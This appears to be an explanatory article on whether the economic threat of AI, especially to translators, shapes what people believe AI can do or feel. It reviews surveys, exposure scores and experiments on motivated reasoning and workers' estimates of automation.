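# Does economic threat shape what people believe AI can do or feel?

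## What does it mean to say that economic threat shapes beliefs about AI?

Economic threat is the prospect that artificial intelligence (AI) will cost a person work, pay or bargaining power, whether or not that person notices it. Psychologists and social scientists have asked whether people who face this threat come to see AI as more or less capable, mind-like or dangerous than other people do. The research stems from the common suspicion that people believe what suits them, but it is much less clear which belief would suit someone whose job is at risk.

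Translators illustrate the difficulty, since software was competing for their work years before chatbots arrived. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 professionals in January and February 2026. One of them, a translator of literary and religious texts who had tried ChatGPT, called its output bland, messy, sometimes inaccurate and "at best, below average". Another thought the tools were overhyped. Yet the interviews also showed a growing worry that machines would take over the creative part of the job and leave little of the translator's role.

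The worry shows up in numbers too. Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, surveyed members of the province's professional association in November and December 2025. Of the 197 who answered the question, 29.4 percent said they were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI translation tools. On AI in translation generally, 44 percent reported mixed feelings and only 4 percent had no strong feeling. (Neither group stands for translators at large. The interviewers recruited partly through their own contacts, and more than four in five of the association's members never started the survey.)

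A translator who is worried about money might come to believe that AI cannot do their work, which is comforting and also a decent argument to use with a client who wants a lower rate. The same worry could just as easily lead them to believe that AI will replace them, which is unpleasant but prompts them to retrain or look for another job while there is still time. In both cases economic threat would shape belief, but in opposite directions, so the effects could cancel out in a survey that only compares averages and look like no effect.

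A translator can think poorly of machine translation and still expect to lose work to it, because a client may buy a worse translation if it is cheaper. In *Automation anxiety and translators*, Vieira (2020) read blogs and forum posts that translators wrote before ChatGPT was released. Most of their criticism of machine translation concerned the technology's limits and its effects on the market, and little of it came from a fear of being outperformed. Perceived job risk, a person's own estimate of the chance that AI will take their job, is therefore partly a belief about clients and employers.

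A low opinion may also be correct. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers preferred human translations, and participants broadly agreed that the AI versions were not ready to publish alone, though they could serve as first drafts for expert translators. Or the low opinion may be a prejudice unrelated to income. In *Human evaluations of machine translation in an ethically charged situation*, Asscher and Glikson (2023) ran an online experiment with 284 people in which the same translation was attributed to either a human or a machine. Both translators and non-translators judged it less accurate and reliable when it was attributed to a machine. A study would have to find a larger difference among translators to show that a stake in the work matters.

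### Threat, exposure and the fear of losing work

Researchers cannot observe economic threat directly, so they use different stand-ins for it. Occupational exposure is an outside estimate of how far AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks. Automatability is a stricter measure, the share of an occupation's core tasks that experts judge machines could perform fully. Both can be estimated without asking workers, whereas perceived job risk is based entirely on what workers report.

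Social psychologists distinguish between realistic and symbolic threats, according to what people feel is in danger. *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter by Gray, Yam and colleagues finished around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, takes this distinction from an older theory of conflict between human groups. Realistic threat is a perceived danger to material interests such as jobs, income or safety. Symbolic threat is a perceived danger to a group's values or identity. It corresponds closely to what other researchers call identity threat, a perceived danger to what makes a person, a profession or humanity distinctive or valued. When a computer beats a Go champion, hardly anyone's wages fall, but an ability that seemed unique to humans no longer seems so. *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) treated the two threats as separate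 outcomes in a study of reactions to autonomous robots. The same software can threaten both the income and the identity of a translator who regards the work as a craft.

Gray and colleagues stress that people can feel threatened with little objective basis. Conversely, a worker in a highly exposed occupation may not feel threatened.

Exposure scores look precise, so it helps to know how people make them. The best-known set comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They started from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human labellers, and separately the language model GPT-4, judged whether access to a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) would cut the time for a task by at least half without lowering quality. A task gets the label E1 if the model alone would do that, E2 if it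 would take additional software built on top of the model, and E0 if neither would. Three scores for each occupation follow:

- α = share of tasks labelled E1
- β = share labelled E1 + 0.5 × share labelled E2
- ζ = share labelled E1 + share labelled E2

α is the low estimate and ζ the high estimate, while β counts a task that needs extra software as half exposed. Interpreters and translators have an α of 76.5 percent under the human labels, the highest of any occupation, and a β of 82.4 percent. That gap implies that about 12 percent of their tasks are labeled E2, which would put ζ near 88 percent.

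These are judgements about written descriptions of tasks, and nobody measured how long workers such as translators took to do them. Eloundou and colleagues leave open whether the saved time would help workers or displace them, and caution that a high score does not mean machines can fully automate an occupation's tasks.

The scores are also dated, since they describe the models of early 2023, as Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Exposure Scores*. They cite a replication by Yin and colleagues, who had three newer models apply the same rubric and found a 3.6-fold divergence in mean exposure. The models disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical work. The choice of score matters less for interpreters and translators, who also score high in *Working with AI* (2025). Its score combines how far AI can carry out an occupation's activities with how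 far it can assist the people who do them.

Exposure to AI may also be a poor measure of economic threat. Lund and colleagues cite a finding by Manning and co-workers that highly exposed occupations tend to employ people with savings, skills and good networks, who could adapt fairly well if AI displaced them. If exposed workers are calm about AI, they may be in denial, or they may have enough savings to feel secure.

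### Which belief?

A capability belief is a belief about which tasks AI can perform and how well, now or by a stated date. The date matters because a translator can rate today's output below average and, without contradiction, expect it to be good enough in five years. The survey question "Can AI do your job?" gives no date, so each respondent has to choose one.

People's beliefs about whether AI *understands* can also differ from their beliefs about what it can do. Someone may trust a system to translate a contract correctly and still hold that it grasps nothing of what the contract means. People may also feel understood by a program that can do very little. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, mostly used simple pattern matching to turn people's statements back into questions. Gray and colleagues recount that it convinced many users they were talking to a human being and left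 them feeling more understood.

Sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, is different again. Psychologists study beliefs about it as part of mind perception, the extent to which people credit something with a mind, whether or not it has one. The standard framework comes from a 2007 study by Heather Gray and her colleagues. More than two thousand people compared pairs of characters, among them a baby, a robot, a dead person and God, on 18 mental capacities. Science News reported in *Two dimensions of mind perception* that the answers fell along two dimensions. *Agency* covers planning, self-control, memory, communication and thought. *Experience* includes hunger, fear, pain, desire and joy. People credited the robot with a fair amount of agency but only about as much experience as the dead person.

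Recent chatbots have not closed that gap. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 US participants rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities on scales from 0 to 100. The agency items covered making plans and exercising self-control, and the experience items covered pain and pleasure. Participants gave Cicero, a system Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, about as much agency as a chicken. They rated ChatGPT as no more capable of pleasure and pain than a rock. In an earlier national survey that Ladak and colleagues cite, however, 10 percent of people believed ChatGPT was sentient and 20 percent believed that at least some existing AI was.

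A translator's income depends on whether a machine can do the work, but has no obvious connection to whether the machine feels pain. Economic threat could therefore change beliefs about what AI can do (agency) without changing beliefs about what it can feel (experience), so a study of one kind of belief provides little evidence about the other.

People who believe AI is dangerous do not necessarily believe it is capable, either. The translators whom Chechelnitsky and colleagues interviewed often thought AI tools were risky because they make mistakes. One worried about misinformation and about errors in legal texts for which nobody could hold the software accountable. Another, a legal translator, compared drafting with AI to boiling something on the stove, since "you can't turn your back to it". Other people fear AI because they expect it to become far too competent. A survey item on whether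 AI is dangerous would not distinguish between these two groups.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

Suppose a study finds that workers in jobs exposed to AI rate it differently from other people. At least four explanations are possible, and they make different predictions about what else the study should find.

| Account | Rating of AI at one's own tasks | Perceived job risk | Effect of use or new facts |
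|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive denial | Lower than equally informed people without a stake would give | Low | Small when the news is unwelcome |
| Heightened alarm | High, especially for the coming years | High | Good performance by AI adds to the fear |
| Learning from use | Close to actual performance, task by task | Follows what the tools turn out to do | Large |
| Plain ignorance | Vague or out of date, too high or too low | Bears little relation to exposure | Large, and similar with or without a stake |

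Defensive denial is a form of motivated reasoning, which means handling evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, beyond what the evidence supports. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) distinguishes the desire to be accurate from the desire to reach a particular answer. A person can have both strongly at once, and the term usually applies when the desire for a particular answer prevails. The paper also describes an unresolved dispute over whether material incentives are enough to trigger motivated reasoning or do so only insofar as they affect a person's sense of self. If the second view is right, a translator who sees the work as a vocation should be more prone to defensive denial than one who sees it as a way to pay the rent, even if both stand to lose the same income.

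Alarm about AI is harder to call wishful thinking, since few people want to be replaced, and it makes more sense as vigilance. Gray and colleagues describe a similar logic in how people detect living things. Mistaking a rock for a cougar is safer than mistaking a cougar for a rock, because the second mistake can be fatal. A worker who overestimates AI may waste some months retraining, but one who underestimates it could lose a career.

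On the learning account, a person's job shapes their beliefs about AI because they use the tools at work. Several of the interviewed translators gave assessments that fit this account. One found AI translation fair into standard French and inadequate into Quebec French. Another, who works with Sanskrit and Prakrit, judged language models better than dictionaries at giving accurate definitions. People who simply denied that AI was capable would be unlikely to give such mixed assessments, and the praise for the Sanskrit definitions runs against the speaker's interest. However, people don't learn everything about AI by using it. In the literary translation study, readers who often used AI were no better than others at spotting which version a machine had produced.

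That study also shows how ignorance can be mistaken for denial. Many participants were sceptical at the start, some because they remembered editing poor AI translations and others, who lacked expertise, because of anecdotes. A professional who used an old system may still hold a low opinion that was once accurate, and to an observer it looks just like a defensive one. To separate the four, researchers need to measure knowledge and use as well as occupation, and preferably include some random assignment.

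People who gain from AI, by contrast, have reason to find it capable. Gray and colleagues cite research in which middle managers and frontline employees were far more sceptical of machines at work than top managers were. The exposure scores also come partly from insiders. *GPTs are GPTs* has four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, which sells the technology. The authors labelled many of the tasks themselves, and the other labellers had reviewed model outputs for the company. None of this shows that the scores are too high. *GPTs are GPTs* acknowledges that its labellers came from too narrow a range of occupations and may have misjudged how well language models perform in unfamiliar ones.

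## How can motivated reasoning be told apart from ignorance and from learning?

To call someone's belief about AI motivated, a researcher needs some idea of what that person would have believed with no stake in the answer. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. For example, the Cultural Cognition Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm* explains politically motivated reasoning by comparing it with a very simple Bayesian model.

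### Bayes' rule, with and without a motive

The rule is easiest to use with odds. Even odds mean a probability of 50 percent, and odds of 4 to 1 mean 80 percent.

- posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are what a person believes before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are what they should believe afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

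Suppose a translator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can do most of their paid work to their clients' satisfaction, then learns that clients in a blind test preferred the machine's version. If this result is four times as likely when AI can do the work as when it can't, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, and the translator should now be 80 percent sure that it can.

This is unwelcome news, and a motivated translator gives it too little weight. A simple way to write that down is to raise the likelihood ratio to a power *w* between 0 and 1:

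- posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^*w*

With *w* = 1 the translator weighs the news fairly, and with *w* = 0 they ignore it. With *w* = ½ the ratio of 4 shrinks to its square root, 2, so the translator ends up 67 percent sure instead of 80. A second, independent test with the same result would bring them to 80 percent, when a fair reader would be at 94. So if all the evidence points one way, someone who halves its weight still gets to the truth, but needs twice as much evidence.

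Mixed evidence is worse, because a motivated reasoner can become confident that AI can't do their job even when the evidence is balanced. Suppose that one test favours AI with a likelihood ratio of 4 and another counts against it just as strongly, with a ratio of ¼. A fair reader who starts at 50 percent stays there. A translator who gives the bad news half its weight, treating the 4 as a 2, and takes the good news in full ends with odds of 2 × ¼ = ½, or 33 percent. After three such pairs, the translator puts the chance that AI can do their job at 11 percent.

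Ignorance and learning fit into the same formula. An ignorant translator may weigh evidence fairly but never have seen the blind test, while one who uses the tools every day has collected more likelihood ratios. Any of these people could say in a survey that they are 67 percent sure, and a researcher could not tell from that answer alone which of them was reasoning badly.

### Why unequal updating does not prove a motive

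People who respond less to bad news than to good are not necessarily engaging in motivated reasoning, because people update their beliefs unevenly for many reasons. In an experiment published in 2019, Coutts had participants estimate the chances of various events, including rolls of virtual dice, historical temperatures and their own ranking on a quiz. Randomly assigned prizes of $80 gave them a financial interest in some of the outcomes. Participants gave more weight to bad news than to good, but they showed the same pattern when the news was neither good nor bad for them. Without those neutral events, the result could easily have been attributed to pessimism.

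Distrust of a source can also produce the same numbers as a motive. Suppose the translator reads about the blind test in a trade magazine and thinks there is a 2 in 7 chance that the magazine would have printed a success story whatever the clients chose. In an honest test, the machine would win with a probability of 80 percent if AI can do the work and 20 percent if it can't, the same ratio of 4 as before. The chance of reading a success story is then 6/7 if AI can do the work and 3/7 if it can't. Because the ratio is now only 2, the translator reasons correctly and still ends up 67 percent confident that AI can do the work, the same as the motivated translator.

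The distrust may itself be motivated. Little (2019), in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, models how a wish about one thing can distort beliefs about another. For example, someone who wants a politician to have done well may come to think that newspapers covering the politician are biased. Similarly, the translator may have decided that the magazine was unreliable only after seeing what it printed. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the translator about the magazine beforehand, or check whether the translator is just as suspicious when the magazine reports that a machine has failed.

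Hutmacher and colleagues discuss a broader version of this problem under the name "observational equivalence". People usually already believe what they want to be true, so either the wish or the belief could lead them to reject a study. Hutmacher and colleagues describe how Celniker and Ditto (2024) tried to separate the two. Participants stated whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. They then rated the methods of a fictitious study, some knowing its results and others not. Both beliefs and wishes contributed to bias in the ratings.

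Motivated reasoning may be easier to distinguish from the effect of prior beliefs when people's jobs are threatened than in party politics. The two are hardest to separate in politics because partisans tend to believe what they want to be true. A translator who expects to be replaced by AI already believes something they don't want to be true. If they still dismiss evidence that AI translates well, that prior belief can't be the reason.

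Thaler avoided the problem another way in *The Fake News Effect* (2020). Participants guessed the answer to a politicised factual question, then received a message saying the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and they had to judge which. If people think the truth is equally likely to lie on either side of their guess, the message gives them no reason to trust or distrust the source. Participants still put too much trust in messages that favoured their own party. A version for translators could ask them to guess what share of a batch of machine translations clients had accepted, then test whether they trusted "lower" more than "higher".

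### Fear of replacement already contains a belief about AI

Many surveys ask people both how much they fear losing work to AI and how capable they think it is. A correlation between the two doesn't show that fear changes how people see the technology, because the causation could easily run the other way. A person who fears replacement has usually first concluded that a machine could do the job, or at least do it well enough for a client who wants to spend less. *How AI threat perception relates to post-adoptive AI agent engagement* describes judgements of replaceability as the core source of feeling threatened. People who see their work as procedural, rule-based or data-heavy are the ones who fear for it.

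Defensive denial would also produce a correlation between fear of AI and high estimates of its abilities. Translators who persuade themselves that AI is useless would feel safe, while those who fail to would be both impressed and afraid. The same correlation would appear in a survey if translators were alarmed, or if they had simply used the software and drawn sensible conclusions, so it is not evidence for any one of these explanations over the others.

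Measuring threat by occupational exposure avoids the circularity, because exposure doesn't depend on how workers feel. But people in exposed occupations also have more opportunities to use AI, so their beliefs could differ from other people's because of what they stand to lose or because of what they have seen AI do. Following the same workers over several years would only partly help, because the release of a better model would raise both their fear and their opinion of AI at the same time.

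### How people misjudge AI with no motive at all

People can be plainly wrong about AI for reasons that have nothing to do with what they want. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge AI as they would judge another person, which they call human projection. If a person can't do an easy sum, it is reasonable to doubt that they can do a hard one. The same inference can be badly wrong for AI, because tasks that are hard for people aren't always hard for AI.

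Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test to ChatGPT 3.5 (now a very old model) and to human participants. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT solved 82 percent and people solved 67 percent, and ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Then 911 other participants predicted ChatGPT's performance and 222 predicted that of a randomly chosen person, with pay that depended on accuracy. As the problems got harder for humans, participants lowered their predictions for ChatGPT about half as steeply as for a person, although they should not have lowered them at all. After seeing one of ChatGPT's answers, they lowered their estimate of its ability more if it had failed an easy problem than a hard one, and raised it more if it had solved a hard problem than an easy one.

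Learning from use doesn't always bring people's beliefs into line with what AI can do. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 participants make 60 decisions each about whether to give a maths problem to a human or an AI, and told them after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. Humans succeeded more often on one set of problems (78 percent against 66) and the AI on the other (66 percent against 23), so the best policy was to split the work. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34 percent of participants ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15 percent when it was presented as an impersonal black box.

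They also ran a field study with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and parenting. About 900 current or expecting parents saw real exchanges in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. Some saw mistakes that a person might make, and others saw stranger ones, though other parents had rated the two kinds as equally useless. For example, a chatbot asked which brand of car seat to buy might make a humanlike mistake by explaining where in the car to install it, or a stranger one by recommending a baby food. The stranger mistakes lowered parents' belief in the chatbot by 80 percent more than the humanlike ones did. Afterwards, 39 percent of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of the others. Yet most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the parents had learned the wrong thing from its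 mistakes.

Translators could easily do the same. One who sees a machine bungle a phrase that any child would understand may decide that it can't handle a contract. Participants in the maths experiments drew the same kind of conclusion with no threat to their jobs, so this need not be defensive denial, even if it looks that way to an observer. Unlike a wish to feel safe, projection produces errors in both directions, so a translator who projects should be too impressed by a brilliant legal translation as well as too dismissive after a silly mistake.

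### The same figures under different labels

Four experimental designs can help distinguish motivated reasoning from ignorance and from learning. Researchers can show people identical figures with different labels, pay them for accurate answers, compare them with people who have nothing at stake, or randomly assign who is exposed to the economic threat.

*Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (Hemesath and Tepe, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments that used the labels. The participants were German adults from an online panel, 1,692 in the first experiment and 2,464 in the second. Both experiments were completed before May 2024. They measured a narrow belief about which of two procedures had performed better according to a small table of results.

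In the first experiment, respondents compared two ways of processing parking permit applications. One had left 348 people satisfied and 98 dissatisfied, and the other had left 202 satisfied and 41 dissatisfied. The first satisfied more people, but the second satisfied a larger share, 83 percent against 78, so respondents had to compare proportions to answer correctly. Some of them, chosen at random, saw the neutral labels "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". Others saw the same figures attributed to specialised clerks and to a fully automated AI. Hemesath and Tepe also swapped the rows, so that the AI was the right answer for some respondents and the clerks for others.

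The second experiment covered two more policy domains. In one, respondents compared the safety of self-driving and conventional cars in test drives, where the better type got through 84 percent of its drives without a dangerous incident and the other 75 percent. In the other, they compared forecasts by psychiatric experts and by an AI program about whether prisoners would reoffend after early release. (A fourth case, about detecting tumours, had to go because of a mistake in the tables.)

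Before seeing any figures, respondents answered questions about their attitudes to AI, such as whether they found it exciting or sinister, and whether the government should regulate it more strictly. Hemesath and Tepe could therefore score how welcome the right answer would be to each person. The table below shows effects relative to people who saw neutral labels.

| Policy domain | Average share correct | Effect of attitudes to AI | Effect of views on regulation |
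|---|---|---|---|
| Parking permits | 52% | About 20 points more likely to be right if the answer was very welcome, over 20 points less likely if very unwelcome | No significant difference |
| Self-driving cars | 66% | Similarly strong | Slight, and hard to interpret |
| Reoffending forecasts | 61% | Clearly less likely to be right if the answer was unwelcome, no significant gain if welcome | Up to 15 points less likely to be right if the answer was unwelcome |

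These effects are large, and differences in arithmetic skill don't explain them, because attitudes to AI made no difference when the labels were neutral. But an average of 52 percent on a question with two possible answers is barely better than chance. Many respondents probably couldn't work out the proportions and had to guess, and someone who already thinks AI is generally good will guess that the AI did better. That guess would reflect a prior belief rather than a wish. Hemesath and Tepe also accept that if respondents treated the table as one more signal of uncertain quality, giving less weight to a surprising result would be less irrational than it looks.

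The experiments also tested attitudes to AI, not economic stakes. Nobody's job was in question, and people can find AI sinister for reasons unrelated to their income. Hemesath and Tepe randomised the labels but couldn't randomise people's attitudes. Showing translators and non-translators the same kind of table about translation quality would come closer to testing economic threat, though the two groups would still differ in more than their economic stake.

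### Paying for accuracy and finding people with no stake

A translator who is privately impressed by AI might disparage it in a survey because doing so is good for business. Paying for correct answers gives the translator a financial reason to answer sincerely. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, such incentives can reduce motivated reasoning, at least to some degree. However, they won't separate ignorance from sincere self-deception, because in both cases people believe their false answers and would bet on them.

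In *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) gave broadly representative samples in Austria, Germany and the UK a 16-question quiz about news, mostly on immigration, climate change, science and inequality. None of the questions were about AI. Respondents earned a euro or a pound for each correct answer on two randomly chosen questions. The researchers used separate opinion questions to class each respondent as neutral or biased on each topic, with the neutral respondents as a comparison group. Even when paid for correct answers, respondents with a bias were more often right when the truth suited them.

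Respondents then retook the quiz with a hint for each question, knowing that the hints were right 75 percent of the time. This gave them much less reason to distrust the hints. When a hint contradicted their answer, they were less willing to change it if the answer fitted their views.

That is better evidence of a motive, but confidence could still explain some of it. After a contrary hint that is right three times out of four, someone who was 80 percent sure of an answer should drop to 57 percent and keep it, while someone who was 70 percent sure should drop to 44 percent and switch. If people feel surer of answers that match their opinions, they will keep those answers more often even without a motive. Cefala and colleagues take no position on how much of the slant comes from preferences and how much from biased priors.

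A comparison group with no stake is harder to find for questions about AI than for a news quiz, because people with no stake usually know less about the work too. If a translator and an accountant disagree about machine translation, the translator may be defensive or may just be better informed. Retired translators, or translators whose jobs are protected by contract, would make a better comparison group. The comparison matters because a translator's low rating of machine translation may not come from economic threat. Asscher and Glikson found that non-translators also rated a translation lower when they thought a machine had produced it.

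The closest thing to such a study for AI is *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In July and August 2026, 296 ordinary participants and 180 professionals from creative industries designed simple computer games with the help of an AI coding agent. Other participants then stated how much they would pay, up to a dollar, to play each game. Many of the designers also watched an AI design a game with no human input. They predicted what players would pay for their own game and for the AI's, and earned money for accurate predictions.

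Before seeing the AI's work, amateur designers expected their own game to fetch 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals expected 17 cents more. Players actually paid more for the AI's games. But from the moment they read the AI's one-paragraph idea for a game, the designers predicted that the AI's game would win.

People in defensive denial would be expected to resist unwelcome news, so this quick reversal looks much more like ignorance followed by learning. The professionals' larger error could reflect a motive, since they have more to lose from AI at work. It could also reflect ordinary pride in their skill, and players did rate the professionals' games above the amateurs'. As Conlon and Schwardmann point out, such a prediction depends on people's views of themselves as well as of the technology. The AI's success also did not reduce anyone's pay in the experiment, so the designers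 had little financial reason to deny it.

### Assigning the threat at random

The cleanest test would change only the motive. In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola writes that scholars of political belief now mostly agree on this, and argues that nobody has yet cleanly isolated the motive.

Economists have come closest to isolating motivated reasoning in abstract games, because a financial motive is easy to assign. In Qiao (2026), *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, participants saw a ball that a computer had drawn from one of two urns and estimated the probability that it came from Urn X. In one block of rounds they earned the same whichever urn it was, and in another they earned more if it was Urn X. The extra money raised their estimates by only 1.7 percentage points on average. Estimates shifted by 0.5 points among the more than 60 percent of participants who weighed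 up the two possible explanations of what they saw, and by 8.4 points among the around 17 percent who tended to pick whichever explanation fitted best and rely on it.

Other experiments disagree about whether money alone biases beliefs. In *Belief updating*, Barron (2021) found that participants stayed close to Bayes' rule when only money was at stake and gave good news no extra weight. But Qiao also reviews a 2011 experiment by Mayraz in which randomly assigned stakes shifted beliefs towards the profitable outcome, especially when participants were less certain. Engelmann and colleagues (2024) found wishful thinking when people stood to lose money but not when they stood to gain it, and more of it when the evidence was ambiguous. These last results may be more relevant to workers, because they face the possible loss of a job and the evidence about what AI can do is often ambiguous. However,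 the small sums used in laboratory experiments are a poor proxy for the stakes of losing a career.

No published experiment appears to have randomly given people an economic stake in AI's success or failure and then measured what they believe AI can do. Several come close. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Prompting a Creative Renaissance?* (2026) describes one in which 295 people imagined they had just graduated. Half read about competing for jobs with AI and automation, and the other half about competing with immigrants and foreign workers. The first group was more inclined to emphasize creative skills in a cover letter. The researchers didn't measure how capable people thought AI was, though the first group's choice of skills might suggest that they thought it was bad at creative work.

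Zhang, Long and Chen (2026), in *When AI threatens future careers*, randomly assigned 205 university students to a scenario in which the threat of replacement by AI was high or low. Students in the high-threat group were more likely to see AI both as a challenge and as an obstacle, but the study did not measure what they thought AI could do. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs About Bots*, ran an experiment with German tax advisers, who tended to underestimate automation. They randomised the information the advisers received, not how much the advisers stood to lose from automation.

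A test for motivated reasoning has to change what people stand to lose without telling them anything new about AI. Adding a question about AI's abilities to a study like Zhang's would not do this. A scenario in which AI is about to replace someone also implies that AI is good at their job, so any change in belief could be a reasonable response to that information. Researchers could instead show translators a batch of machine translations, pay them for accurate estimates of how many a client had accepted, and promise a random half of the translators a bonus if the number turned out to be low. If that half gave lower estimates, the difference would be hard to explain by anything but the bonus.

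If the effect were as small as Qiao's average of 1.7 points, and estimates had a standard deviation of 25 points, a study would need roughly 3,400 translators in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Taking repeated estimates from the same translators with and without the bonus, as Qiao did with the urns, would reduce that number.

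## Do workers underrate what AI can do in their own jobs?

Researchers lack an experiment that randomly assigns workers' economic stake, so they ask workers what share of their job machines could do and compare the answers with experts' estimates. Most workers guess lower than the experts. Defensive denial could explain the gap, but workers might also never have thought about the question, or might know something about the job that the experts missed.

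The most detailed figures come from *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2023), which surveyed 3,012 employed people in Germany in May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT's release. Respondents chose their occupation from a list of more than 4,000 and estimated the percentage of its core tasks that machines could do. Their answers show what they believed computers and machines in general could do, but few can have had chatbots in mind.

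The researchers compared the answers with each occupation's automatability in the Job-Futuromat, a public database from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. The institute's experts judge whether existing computers or computer-controlled machines could do each core task unaided. Scores range from 0 percent for social workers to 100 percent for administrative employees and people who clean machines, plant and containers. The study used scores based on the technology of 2019.

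Of the respondents, 67.5 percent guessed too low, 21.4 percent guessed too high, and 11.1 percent came within five percentage points of the score. Guesses correlated only weakly with scores (0.2). In highly automatable occupations, where the score was at least 50 percent, the median guess was 30 percent and the median score was 75 percent. In the other occupations, the median guess was 20 percent and the median score was 25 percent.

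### How much of the error is ignorance?

A straight line through those two pairs of medians shows how little the guesses responded to the scores:

- guess = 15 + 0.2 × benchmark

A benchmark of 25 gives a guess of 20, and a benchmark of 75 gives a guess of 30. So when the benchmark rises by 50 points, the typical guess rises by 10. The error, benchmark minus guess, is 0.8 × benchmark − 15. It is 5 points at a benchmark of 25 and 45 points at 75, and for an occupation that scores 100 it would be 65. (Any two points fit a line, so this is only a convenient way to describe the medians.)

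Weak knowledge alone can make the error grow like this. Someone who has little idea how their occupation compares with others should guess close to the average for all occupations, adjusting slightly for what they do know. The average benchmark in the sample was 51.3 percent. A worker who gave that average a weight of 0.8 and their own occupation's true score a weight of 0.2 would guess about 41 + 0.2 × benchmark. The line for workers' actual guesses has the same slope but is 26 points lower.

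| | Less automatable occupations | Highly automatable occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Median benchmark | 25% | 75% |
| Guess expected from weak knowledge alone | 46% | 56% |
| Actual median guess | 20% | 30% |
| Shortfall | 26 points | 26 points |

On this reading, workers in less automatable occupations were no better informed than the others. Weak knowledge alone would have made their guesses 21 points too high, but something else lowered the guesses by 26 points, so the two errors nearly cancelled out. In highly automatable occupations, both errors lowered the guesses.

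The unexplained 26 points could be optimism. If so, it was as strong among workers with little to fear from machines as among those with a lot to fear, whereas defensive denial should be stronger in the second group. However, this result depends heavily on the weight of 0.2. If workers know their occupations well enough to justify a weight of 0.5, the same medians imply a shortfall of 18 points in the less automatable occupations and 33 in the highly automatable ones, which looks much more like denial. The survey can't show which weight is right, because it recorded what people said but not what they knew.

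Workers in highly automatable occupations were slightly less confident in their guesses than other workers, at 4.3 compared with 4.6 on a seven-point scale. This is weak evidence for ignorance over wishful thinking, because a belief offers less comfort to someone who doubts it.

The benchmark could also be too high. It counts a task as automatable if a machine could do it, regardless of the machine's cost or whether customers would accept it. It gives every core task equal weight, although a worker may spend most of the week on one of them. Container cleaners score 100, but one who sees few such machines at work could reasonably doubt that score. The benchmark's age can't explain an overestimate, because a score based on 2019 technology should have been too low by 2022.

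Whether workers seem to underrate machines depends on whose estimate is the benchmark, and German workers look much more realistic against another one. *Debating the Future of Work* (2020) cites a German government study in which 13 percent of employees thought a machine was likely to replace their work. It compares this with an estimate by the economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn that about 12 percent of German workers face a high risk of automation. The similar percentages don't show that the employees who expected to be replaced were the ones at high risk, and believing your job is at risk is different from estimating how many of its tasks could be automated.

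### Telling workers the figure

In an experiment within their survey, Lergetporer and colleagues told a random subset of respondents the automatability score of their occupation. To measure the effect of this information, they then asked all respondents to estimate the share of core tasks in their particular job that machines could do.

Without the information, the average answer was 26.8 percent, about 25 points below the average score of these workers' occupations. The information raised the average answer by 5.1 points. Nearly all of the increase came from workers in highly automatable occupations, whose average rose 12.9 points from 30.3 percent. The average among workers in other occupations fell by 2.4 points. So the workers who received the worst news revised their beliefs the most, whereas people in outright denial would have dismissed it.

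The news also raised an index of their concerns about their working future by 9.7 percent of a standard deviation, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The rise was 15.9 percent of a standard deviation among workers in highly automatable occupations. These workers became more likely to agree that new technologies would replace many of their tasks and that their job would no longer exist in a few years. They also rated their chance of retraining for another occupation within two years 5.2 percentage points higher.

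None of this rules out a milder form of motivated reasoning. The workers in highly automatable occupations ended up at about 43 percent, still far below the experts. They may have given unwelcome news too little weight, but they may also have distrusted the source or believed with good reason that their own job was unlike others in their occupation. Some of the change in their estimates may not reflect a change in belief, because respondents gave them soon after seeing the experts' number and could have just moved towards it.

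A later German survey found that such news can have a lasting effect on what people say they will do. For *Worker Beliefs about Occupational Mobility*, Heß and Miano (2026) invited full-time employees aged 20 to 50 by letter in November 2024 and analysed answers from 4,506 of them. A random group of 218, all in occupations with high automation potential, read about the growing risk of displacement and saw the share of automatable tasks in their own occupation and in two alternatives. Respondents without this information put their chance of looking for a job in such an alternative at about 14 percent, and the information raised it by almost 5 percentage points. Among those who answered again nine months later, the effect was about 8 points, though the sample was small. This lasting effect suggests that people did not simply dismiss the news.

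### Employers who judge their own staff

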